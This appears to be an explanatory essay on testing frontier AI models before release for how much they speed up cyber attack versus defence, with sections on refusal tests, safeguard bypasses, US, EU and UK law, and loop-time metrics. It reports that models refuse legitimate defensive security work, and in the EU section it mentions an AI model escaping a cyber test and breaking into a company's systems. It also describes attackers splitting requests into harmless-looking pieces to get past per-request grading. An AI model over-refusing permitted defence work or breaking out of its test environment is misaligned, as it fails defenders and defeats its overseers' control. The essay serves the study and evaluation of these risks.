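# Testing before release whether an AI model speeds up cyber attack or cyber defence

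## What would the test decide, and why is checking refusals not enough?

A vulnerability is a mistake in software that weakens its security. An exploit is a working use of a vulnerability, such as a program that makes a web server reveal stored passwords. A patch is the vendor's change to the code that removes the vulnerability. Attackers and defenders search the same code for the same vulnerabilities, and until recently both depended on a small number of specialists. Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, can now do part of this work, and some can find vulnerabilities, turn them into exploits and write patches. Before releasing such a model, a developer needs to know whether it will shorten the time attackers need to turn a vulnerability into damage, the time defenders need to get a patch installed, or both.

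A zero-day is a vulnerability that the vendor has not yet fixed, often because the vendor doesn't know about it. An N-day is a publicly known vulnerability that usually has a patch, though many users have not installed it. N-days cause a large share of real-world harm, according to *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. A patch shows attackers where to look because it changes the faulty code, but working backwards from the patch to an exploit used to be slow. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after the patch for the flaw it exploited, and in a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant, 16 of 25 vulnerabilities took a month or more to exploit.

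A language model only produces text, so to act on a computer it needs a harness, the software that gives it tools and carries out its actions. A model that issues a command, reads the result and chooses the next command is an agent. In one of Xiao and colleagues' experiments, the harness provided only a command line and a text editor in a closed Linux environment with no internet connection. An agent's score reflects both the model and the harness. Other developers equip their agents differently, which makes their results hard to compare, as the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI) has pointed out.

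### The two loops

The offensive loop is the sequence of steps an attacker takes to get from a flaw to damage. The attacker finds a flaw, or picks one that is already public, and then judges its exploitability, meaning whether it can be used for an attack in a given system. Many flaws sit in code that no outsider can reach. If the flaw looks usable, the attacker builds an exploit, chooses a target that runs the vulnerable software, and carries out the attack, which includes delivering the exploit and avoiding detection. Xiao and colleagues measured exploit building and say that the other steps take time and resources too. But the shortage of experts used to delay exploit building more than any other step.

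The defensive loop also starts with a flaw, which the defender finds or hears about and ranks against everything else that needs attention. Someone writes a patch, tests that it removes the flaw without breaking anything else, and ships it. The loop ends only when the owners of the affected machines install the patch. Release and installation are slow even for well-run products. For the Firefox flaws in Xiao and colleagues' study, the median time from a fix appearing in the public code to the release of the updated browser was 19 days. Microsoft's Autopatch service typically needs seven days to offer an update to 90% of its enrolled devices, and forces a restart only on day 11. Medical devices and industrial control systems often wait longer, because their operators can interrupt them only in fixed maintenance periods.

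Loop time is the time from the start of a loop to its end, and the test would compare loop time with and without the model. The exposure window is the time between the existence of a working exploit and the installation of the fix on the affected machines. A model could speed up every defender and still lengthen that window if it sped up attackers more. General arguments do not settle which side would benefit more. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collected nine arguments for an attacker's advantage and nine for a defender's, and concluded that AI would improve some aspects of the contest, hinder others and leave the rest unchanged. These mixed effects are a reason to measure each stage of the loops separately.

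### The release decision

An admissibility test is a pre-release test that helps determine whether a developer releases a model, to whom and on what conditions. The outcome could be general release, a delay, or trusted access, in which only vetted users receive the model or its cyber functions. No institution is known to run a test under this name, but companies set their own capability thresholds, and Executive Order 14409 created a US designation, "covered frontier model", for models above a classified level of cyber ability.

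This became practical on April 7, 2026, when Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the company did not plan to make generally available. Eleven partner organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software received it for defensive work. Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Its researchers were more troubled by the model's ability to build exploits than by its ability to find flaws. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) names exploit building as one of the primary reasons for the restricted release, and in particular the model's capacity to join partial results into a complete attack. Patching lagged behind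 discovery, and Anthropic withheld the details of over 99% of the vulnerabilities it had found because they still had no patch.

The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?*, was more sceptical of the decision to withhold Mythos from general release. The UK's AI Security Institute had found OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was already on general release, comparable in ability, and Schneier suspected that Anthropic lacked the resources to serve Mythos to everyone and was presenting this limit as a responsible choice. He still considered the danger real, because in his judgement finding and exploiting flaws is easier than finding and fixing them, and many systems never receive a patch. An admissibility test could have settled whether Mythos shortened the offensive loop by more than the models already on sale, though not what Anthropic's motives were. By June, Axios'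 *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described the leading laboratories as converging on selective access, so the same dispute can arise with each new model.

### What a refusal test leaves out

The obvious safety check is a refusal test. Evaluators send the model requests that its developer's policy prohibits and count how often it declines. According to the Frontier Model Forum, thorough evaluators also include requests that deserve a cautious answer and requests that the model should fulfil. They repeat the prompts over several turns and combine them with jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting round a model's safeguards. Refusal tests are worth running because a model that writes ransomware for any customer who asks is unfit for general release. But the score is a share of requests, so it doesn't measure how much time the model saves attackers or defenders.

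Suppose a researcher publishes a flaw in a software library that reads image files, and someone asks a model whether the flaw affects a certain photo-printing product. The model reads the product's code and replies that it does, because the product passes customers' pictures to the faulty function. With that reply, a defender who looks after forty products knows to patch this one first, and an attacker knows which companies to target first. The model has sped up both defence and attack, but a refusal test would record nothing wrong in either case because no sensible policy would prohibit the question.

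Some invented figures make the omission clearer. Suppose that answering the question by hand takes either side two days. The attacker then needs ten days to build an exploit, and the defender needs 18 to test and install the patch. The exploit works on day 12 and the patch is installed on day 20, so the exposure window is eight days. A model that answers the question in minutes brings both dates forward by two days and leaves the window at eight days. A model that also cuts the time to build the exploit to one day widens the window to 17 days. Both models could have the same refusal rate if the second gives its help in pieces that each look harmless.

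Attackers do divide their work like this. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026), from the AI security company Irregular, cites GTG-1002, an espionage operation that Anthropic reported in 2025, in which individually minor requests added up to a serious attack. A grader who marks each answer separately can pass all of them.

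Models also wrongly refuse to help defenders. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) draws on 2,390 examples from a US collegiate cyber defence competition. Models refused defensive requests containing security-sensitive words 2.72 times as often as neutral requests with the same meaning. They refused 43.8% of requests for help with hardening a system and 34.3% of requests for malware analysis, and they refused more often when the user said the work was authorised. The exact rates may not hold for professionals working on live networks. Still, training a model to refuse more readily may improve its refusal score while slowing defenders' work.

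The safeguards also change after the test. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model, with heavy safeguards on Fable 5 for general use and fewer on Mythos 5, which went to a small group of trusted defenders. Researchers at Amazon then found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Within weeks Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases and also stops more harmless coding work. A refusal score from early June therefore no longer described the product that went back on sale on July 1. Since October 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has also offered vetted security professionals three tiers of access with reduced blocking, so what a single model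 refuses now depends on the customer.

Safeguards can also disappear entirely. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that safety training changes a model's surface behaviour but leaves its underlying capabilities in place, and that further training on harmful material can undo that safety training.

### Judging requests by their content

Irregular's proposal shows how careful a refusal policy can be. Linder and colleagues gave three frontier models two requests for identical actions in a cloud storage account, which differed only in the opening words about purpose. All three models refused one and complied with the other. Since anyone can lie about purpose, Linder and colleagues would ignore the stated purpose and rate the technical substance of each request on five parameters.

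| Parameter | What the experts judge | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive Action Contribution | How much of an attack the model would carry out by complying | Four, from almost none to near-full automation |
| Offensive Risk | The harm if the user means ill, including its scale, its reversibility and the chance of detection | Five, from negligible to catastrophic |
| Technical Complexity | The expertise that the response demonstrates | Four, from non-expert to specialist with ten or more years' experience |
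| Defensive Benefit | How far the response could improve the user's own security | Four, from negligible to essential |
| Expected Frequency for Legitimate Users | How often honest users make such a request | Five, from almost never to routinely |

Security practitioners wrote and labelled a collection of requests, then looked for pairs that seemed alike but deserved different treatment. When the categories failed to separate such a pair, the authors redrew the categories. In one pair, both requests concerned software that starts automatically, one on Cisco network equipment and the other on Windows. MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attack techniques, puts both in the same class. Irregular's experts rated the Cisco request as riskier, more demanding and less common among honest users, which gives a developer grounds to refuse it and answer the Windows request.

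The framework assesses offensive use answer by answer, on the grounds that a small number of capable attackers do most of the damage, but it adds up defensive value over all users. A developer can choose its own trade-off between the two. The strictest sample policy permits only requests with low risk and at least moderate defensive benefit, and Irregular admits that the policy would block a good deal of legitimate work.

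This is a clearly better way to decide which requests to refuse than a list of forbidden topics, but it does not measure speed. The question about the photo-printing product would probably be rated as a small contribution to an attack, useful to defenders and common among them, so a sound policy would let the model answer it. We would still not know how the answer affects the exposure window. Technical Complexity comes closest to measuring speed, but it records the expertise in an answer, not the hours the answer saves. The paper lists the gap between a user's own skill and the model's as a possible extension, which is close to uplift, the improvement in people's performance when they have the model.

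The labels also have problems, because experts assign them by hand, sometimes disagree, and judge each request in isolation. Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome* therefore calls safeguards on individual requests "necessary but not sufficient". *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (2026) proposes also considering where an agent is acting, so that it always refuses offensive work on the systems of a hospital or power grid, for example. In that paper's tests, current models' refusals depended on the wording of the request and hardly at all on where the agent was acting. The paper also argues that a user's authorisation can't be reliably verified, so any refusal policy has to rely on a guess about the fact that matters most in law.

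### Ability and product

The alternative is safeguards-off testing, in which evaluators reduce the refusals and filters to measure what the model can do. Xiao and colleagues tested this way and found that Anthropic's publicly available models could build some exploits, though fewer than Mythos Preview. Such a score still holds if the classifiers change, but it describes a model without the safeguards that ordinary customers get. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 should get the same safeguards-off score because they are the same model, so the score would not explain why only Fable 5 went on general sale. Anthropic based its case for selling Fable 5 on the safeguards. It says its own teams, outside firms and the US and UK governments tested them for thousands of hours in total.

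Defenders who use the public product also run into refusals, so measuring patching time on the unfiltered model will overstate how much the product helps them.

An admissibility test therefore needs both measurements for both loops. Developers can take them at the stages the Frontier Model Forum describes for evaluations: before any safeguards are in place, after the developer has added them, and again as close to deployment as possible. The first evaluation shows what an attacker would gain if the safeguards failed, and the later ones show what customers will get. If the results differ widely, the case for release depends on the safeguards, so the developer has to repeat the test of the finished product whenever it changes them.

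## Does any law require such a test today?

As of December 2026, no law in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom requires a developer to measure, before release, how much a model speeds up both cyber attack and cyber defence. EU law comes closest, because it requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them for serious risks, and the official code of practice counts cyber offence among those risks. The US government runs a voluntary testing scheme, though in June 2026 it used a power designed for controlling exports to force a model off the market. British government testers need developers' consent to test their models.

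### Executive Order 14409

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, which is a president's instruction to federal agencies. Its official text is the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave three bodies 60 days to set up a testing procedure: the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, the military's signals-intelligence agency) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, which helps protect civilian networks).

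These agencies first develop a classified benchmark to measure a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" and set a threshold on it. A model above the threshold becomes a covered frontier model. The director of the NSA makes that determination after consulting CISA, the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cyber policy in the White House. The agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company isn't guaranteed to see how its own model scored.

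Companies take part voluntarily. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development would count as covered. If it would, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". Even one day of access would satisfy the order. The release to trusted partners may come long before the public gets the model. The developer and the government can choose these partners together, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.

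This arrangement could speed up defence, because defenders would get the model before most attackers. Elsewhere in the order, Trump told agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. He also told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for vulnerabilities and the distribution of patches. But in section 3 he didn't tell anyone to measure whether any of these defenders patch faster with the model. The agencies may have included patching in the benchmark, but outsiders can't tell.

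Section 3 ends with an express statement that nothing in it authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing a model. A company that never contacts the government therefore breaks no rule, and section 3 sets no consequence for a model that crosses the threshold. Nobody can go to court to enforce the order against the government either.

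The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, lists possible gaps in a voluntary scheme. Major developers may decline to take part, the agencies may define covered models too narrowly, and the review may be too short to find the risks. Trump also left the agencies to pay for the work out of existing budgets. Another worry is that the government's own systems would attract attackers because they would hold sensitive details of models and cyber threats.

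### The August framework and the testing agreements

The agencies finished the framework roughly on time. In *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, Rozen (2026) reported for Reuters on August 3 that the administration had settled the details and would discuss them with companies. The White House official did not immediately explain which metrics the government would use or how it would report results. According to *White House finalises voluntary AI hacking tests for frontier models*, by the digital-policy project CADE, the government also had not disclosed the threshold, the test method, or what would happen if a model showed very advanced offensive ability.

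*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, from CBS News, reports that the White House had not published the framework by September 10. It was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, an article on the legal site Lawfare, asked which models it covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Keeping the test tasks secret is easy to defend, since a developer could train a model on tasks it had seen, but that reason does not justify hiding who receives the results or what the government may do with them.

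A second arrangement for testing models predates the order. On May 5, 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards institute, NIST, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it evaluate their models before and after release. OpenAI and Anthropic had made such agreements in 2024 and renegotiated them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. By the May announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often gave it versions with reduced or no safeguards, and its staff can work in classified facilities.

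These agreements give the government's testers good access, but they are voluntary, and as of May CAISI had no permanent basis in law. The Congressional Research Service notes that the earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for publishing results. It is also unclear how CAISI's evaluations relate to the NSA's benchmark. Commerce made CAISI the industry's main point of contact for testing, but Trump's order gives the NSA the decision about covered models and gives Commerce, through NIST, only a consulting role.

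By October the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Under that name it joined the NSA and CISA in issuing voluntary practices for handling incidents, which National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes. Its independence came into doubt in November, when the Associated Press reported that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). Another AP story, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (ABC News, 2026), describes the centre as a tiny division that has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Outsiders may therefore never see the results, even if the centre tests every new American model.

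On December 3, administration officials met Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which have all signed a White House accord on AI. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports one more set of promises from the companies. Each is to set up its own safety team and engage an outside auditor to check its models by December 31, and to have minimum internal controls in place by January 31, 2027. The controls are meant to stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. An auditor could approve them without measuring how much faster a customer could build an exploit with the model.

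### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Ten days after Trump signed the order, his administration used a much stronger power, export controls. On June 12 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter about Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the company had released three days earlier. The government did not publish the letter, but a US official confirmed that Commerce had sent it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, including foreigners on its own staff in the United States. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

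Lutnick had used an "is-informed" letter, in which Commerce privately tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce regularly sends such letters about chips and chip-making equipment bound for China. Lutnick's letter cited two legal grounds. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries of concern, such as China and Russia.

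Mayer Brown doubts that these provisions reach that far. Earlier export rules dealt with a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and Commerce had never treated a model itself as controlled technology. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting someone use software remotely, without handing over the technology or source code, is not an export. Congress is considering a bill that would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that Commerce does not already have it. The second ground concerns particular countries, but the letter covered foreigners of every nationality. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal-technology company with employees in Canada, sued to have the directive struck down.

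The suspension lasted less than three weeks. On June 26 Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5. Commerce ended the whole directive on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*.

The evidence behind the directive is disputed. According to press reports that Mayer Brown summarises, another US company had warned officials of a bypass that gave access to the model's unrestricted cyber abilities, including finding zero-days and writing working exploits. Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government gave it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read a body of code and fix the flaws in it. Anthropic found that the demonstration had turned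 up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find.

Anthropic had an interest in playing the matter down, and the government has not published its account. But if Anthropic is right, the request that led to the suspension was one that defenders make every day. In that case, the decision should have depended on whether Fable 5 gave an attacker more help than the models already on sale, which an admissibility test could have shown. The agencies were still developing their benchmark in June, so the government made its decision without the measurement that Trump had just ordered.

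### Is the voluntary scheme a licence in practice?

Adam Conner, who wrote the Lawfare article, works on technology policy at a Washington think tank. His *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, argues that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step created one. In his view, the administration now decides what standards models must meet, who gets them early and when the public may have them.

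Besides the action against Anthropic, Conner relies on the launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. On June 26, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI released the model only to a small group of partners, and it had told the government which partners were taking part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had planned an open launch but changed course at the government's request. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad launch. Conner grants that OpenAI may have agreed voluntarily. But he thinks that because OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic, any later request carried an implied threat.

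Other critics have reached similar conclusions. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* includes the criticism that the administration has built an "arbitrary, post-hoc system", the worst version of the licensing it used to oppose. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence institute RUSI, describes the order and the directive as parts of one shift that moves decisions about access to AI out of open politics and into national security.

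The order's wording is against them, and the administration says the scheme gives it no authority to delay or prevent a release. Both sides can be right about the law, because the order's ban on mandatory licensing applies only to section 3, and section 5 preserves agencies' powers under other laws. On a plain reading, Commerce could send another export-control letter to a company that declined the voluntary test, or to one that took it and did well, if the courts accept Commerce's view of its powers.

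Conner's evidence shows that the government influenced when two companies could offer their models to the public, but not that either model had to pass a test. A licensing regime would normally have an application procedure and known criteria, and nobody outside the scheme can check whether the August framework has them. The government held back both releases without any published measurement of what the models could do, so developers had no score to aim for.

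Conner asks Congress to set requirements for frontier models and to allow temporary restrictions on them, subject to mandatory disclosure and court review. Anthropic also says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set by statute. Members of Congress have introduced bills that would move toward such rules, including one that would require certain models to be evaluated before deployment.

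### Who checks the benchmark?

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and judges models by it. This weakness would remain even if every company took part, because no outside expert is in a position to catch a mistake in the benchmark. If the tasks rewarded a model for finding flaws that no attacker could reach, for example, the NSA might designate a model that barely shortens the offensive loop and miss one that shortens it a great deal.

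The objection is slightly overstated, because Trump told the Treasury and CISA to develop the benchmark together with the NSA. Still, the NSA takes part in both tasks, and all the bodies involved belong to the same government.

Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint outside assessors from the Federally Funded Research and Development Centers, which do research for the government under contract. Her candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and a centre run by MITRE. They have secure facilities and experience in cyber security, and they take no money from the developers whose models they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. She also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does, because companies currently can't tell whether they qualify.

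Liu accepts that an extra assessor would take time and money. A harder problem is that these centres depend for their contracts on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They would be much less independent of the agency whose benchmark they were checking than of the developers. The proposal is still an improvement, since assessors with the right clearances could find technical errors without making the tasks public, but participation would remain voluntary.

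### State laws

Several US states have gone further than Congress. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI wants Congress to turn three recent or pending state laws (California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315) into a single federal law that would override the states. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to summarise those assessments when they release a new frontier model. Developers choose the tests, so they can comply without measuring loop time. New York's law takes effect in January 2027.

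### European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers to test general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ elementary calculations. Under Article 55, the developer must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model behave harmfully. The developer must also assess and reduce the risks it finds. The article does not specify which cyber abilities to test.

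The European Commission's code of practice, published in July 2025, is more specific. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the Act, and those that don't sign must show it another way. Signatories must always assess four risks, including cyber offence. This covers models that make attacks easier for less skilled people or increase the damage attackers can do, for example by automating the discovery of vulnerabilities and the writing of exploits. Signatories send the Commission a report on the model, normally before they put it on the EU market, and in most cases they must bring in independent evaluators.

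A developer could meet these duties with a good test of how much a model speeds up the offensive loop. It would not have to test the defensive loop in the same way, so the Commission could learn that a model speeds up exploit writing without learning whether it speeds up patching as much. The developer would also decide, within the code's rules, whether the remaining risk was acceptable. EU law does not require an official to approve a model before release.

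The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since August 2, 2026. Unlike Lutnick's letter, its powers rest on a statute written for AI models. Under Article 92 it may evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts, either if the developer's documents are insufficient or to investigate a systemic risk. It can demand access to the model, including its source code. Article 93 allows it to require safety measures and to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

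Developers must also report serious incidents, but the definition has gaps. In July an OpenAI research model escaped from a cyber test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* argues that the Act's definition would probably not have required a report, because Hugging Face does not count as critical infrastructure and "serious harm to property" seems to refer to physical objects. The Commission has recognised the gap, and its guidelines on AI models offer what the institute calls a workaround. Without it, the Commission might not be officially told about an event that revealed a good deal about a model's offensive ability.

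### United Kingdom

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has no legal right to demand access to a model. Developers give it access by agreement, and it has routinely tested advanced models before release. In May, for example, Microsoft announced an agreement with AISI alongside its American agreement, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*.

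In September, Washington put pressure on this arrangement. Politico reported that the US Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their newest models until the US government had tested them. A senior US official called this the policy for every new frontier model and said the aim was to secure American systems first, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

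In practice, Anthropic did not give AISI its Claude Mythos 5.1 model, explaining that only a set of US organisations could have it. AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, as AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee. A brief American review before British testing would do little harm, but an indefinite one would leave AISI testing models after customers had them.

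The White House may since have reversed its decision. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026), a newsletter article of October 11, cites reports in The Telegraph that it had. There is less evidence for the reversal than for the original request, and two days after the article Conner still listed the sharing of models with foreign governments as an open question. AISI's access matters beyond Britain because its comparison of GPT-5.5 with Mythos gave outsiders a way to check a developer's claims, and because its American counterpart no longer publishes its research.

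## How can a test measure whether a model speeds up attack or defence?

Loop time depends heavily on when evaluators start and stop the clock. For a zero-day, the attacker's clock starts when the search for a flaw begins. For an N-day, it starts when the flaw or its patch becomes public, because the attacker no longer has to search for the flaw. The attacker's loop ends in damage, but evaluators can't lawfully attack a real company, so they stop the clock at a working exploit or at a successful attack in a cyber range, which is a closed, simulated network. The defender's clock should run until owners have installed the fix, not just until the patch passes its tests.

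### The baseline

A loop time is hard to interpret without another to compare it with. One possible baseline is work done without AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a baseline of attackers who make little or no use of AI. Experts estimate how a model with a given benchmark score would change the factors that determine the risk, such as an attack's chance of success.

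The other baseline is the best model that attackers can already get. Suppose an attacker needs 15 days without AI, 12 days with the models now on sale, and 7.5 days with the new one. The new model makes the attacker twice as fast as they would be without AI, but only 1.6 times as fast as they are with existing models. The second figure matters more for the release decision, because withholding the new model would not remove the help attackers already get from other products. Anthropic relied on this comparison when it objected to the suspension of Claude Fable 5.

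But comparing each model only with the one before it can hide a large total speedup. If five models in a row each cut the attacker's loop by 15%, no single cut looks alarming, but together they shorten a 15-day loop to less than seven days. Evaluators therefore need both baselines. They should also keep their no-AI times from early tests, because specialists who still work without AI will probably become hard to find.

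### Uplift and working alone

To measure uplift, evaluators give the model to one group of people, withhold it from a similar group, and compare the results. They can also measure what the model does alone by giving an agent the task and timing it. Autonomous runs are cheaper, but their times can understate or overstate how much the model helps people. A model that never completes an exploit by itself may still supply the one step on which an expert was stuck. If a model writes a patch in ten minutes but an engineer then spends a day checking it, the vendor may save very little time.

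*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of uplift. Capability uplift lets more people launch sophisticated attacks, and throughput uplift lets attackers work faster and on a larger scale. Loop time measures throughput uplift well but capability uplift badly, because a novice who could never have built the exploit without the model has no unaided time to compare with. So evaluators also have to report how many people finish the task.

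*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) combines both effects in one ratio, called volume uplift. It multiplies the number of attackers by the number of attempts each one makes, then divides the result with AI by the result without it. If AI doubled each attacker's attempts and brought in 50% more attackers, volume uplift would be three. The paper generally estimates more attacks with AI, although it estimates fewer in one espionage scenario.

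### Why the slowest stage matters most

Speeding up a stage can save at most the time that stage used to take. Amdahl's law gives the effect on the whole loop. If a stage takes up a share *p* of the loop's time and a model makes that stage *s* times faster, the whole loop becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. If the stage takes up 10% of the time, the loop can become at most about 1.11 times faster, even if the model finishes the stage instantly.

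Rodriguez and colleagues apply similar reasoning to the effort that attacks require. They argue that the main danger of frontier AI in this field is a sharp drop in the effort needed for stages that used to take a lot of time or rare expertise. Their method starts with a "basket" of typical attacks, like the basket of goods used to measure inflation. To fill it, they analysed more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with other incident records. They divide each attack into seven phases, identify those that take the most time or expertise, and choose tests for them. Each test should measure how long the model takes compared with a person or other tools, how often it succeeds, how much skill its user still needs, and how easily it can repeat the task on other targets.

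The researchers recruited ten attack specialists at Google to check which phases were expensive. The specialists estimated the days of work and direct expenses a colleague of median skill would need to repeat, without AI, 13 famous attacks, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and the Equifax breach. The researchers converted the days into money at a salary of $500,000 and counted any phase that made up at least 10% of the total cost as a bottleneck.

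Weaponization, in which an attacker prepares the exploit and any malicious software, took 35.94% of the resources on average. Reconnaissance, meaning research on the target, took 19.20%. Exploitation, which here means using the prepared exploit on the target, took 9.82%. By these averages, a model that halved the resources needed for weaponization would reduce the total needed for an attack by about 18%, while one that halved the resources needed for exploitation would reduce it by about 5%. Once weaponization takes half the resources, reconnaissance becomes the most resource-intensive phase, so evaluators have to repeat the analysis as models improve.

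These shares are rough because the researchers chose attacks with exceptional impact, and only one or two specialists estimated the shares for each attack. Cost also differs from time, since ten people working in parallel finish sooner than one person but don't cost less. When Rodriguez and colleagues tried the method on Gemini 2.0 Flash, they reported the share of challenges it solved but not how long it took. Evaluators can use the framework to decide which stages of an attack to time, but it doesn't include a similar analysis of the defender's stages.

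### A worked example

The choice of measure can change the verdict, as an invented example shows. An attacker and a defender start looking for the same flaw on the same day. The attacker needs 10 days to find it and 5 to build an exploit, 15 in all. The defender needs 10 days to find it, 4 to write a patch, 5 to test it and 1 to ship it. The owners of the affected machines then take 20 days to install the patch, bringing the defender's total to 40.

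If a model halves every stage except shipping and installation, the attacker's total falls to 7.5 days and the defender's to 30.5. In the table, the gap is the exposure window, measured to the last installation. The final column gives the average machine's exposure, assuming owners install the patch at an even pace over the 20 days.

| Who has the model | Exploit ready (day) | Last machine patched (day) | Gap (days) | Average machine exposed (days) |
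|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 15 | 40 | 25 | 15 |
| Both sides | 7.5 | 30.5 | 23 | 13 |
| Attackers only | 7.5 | 40 | 32.5 | 22.5 |
| Defenders only | 15 | 30.5 | 15.5 | 6 |

When both sides have the model, attackers become 2 times faster and defenders only 1.31 times faster, so an evaluator who compares speeds would report that the model favours attack. But defenders save 9.5 days and attackers save 7.5, which shrinks the gap between them from 25 days to 23. An evaluator who measures the gap could therefore report that the model favours defence. Neither would be mistaken, so evaluators must state their measure before they see the results.

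The gap in days is the better measure for the owner of one of these machines, because an attacker can break in during that time. The ratio matters more when attackers go on to look for other flaws. An attacker who needs 15 days per exploit can build one more in a gap of 25 days, while an attacker who needs 7.5 days can build three more in a gap of 23 days.

The defenders-only row also shows that the last machine represents the others poorly. The gap falls by 38%, but the average exposure falls by 60%, because the patch ships on day 10.5 and more than a fifth of the machines have it before the exploit exists.

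Installation takes half of the defender's original loop, and the model doesn't shorten it. Halving installation time would save 10 days, slightly more than the model saves by halving the time for finding, writing and testing combined. A test that covered only patch writing would miss nearly all of this. Even a model that wrote the patch instantly would cut the defender's total only from 40 days to 36.

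### The Oracle's Gambit

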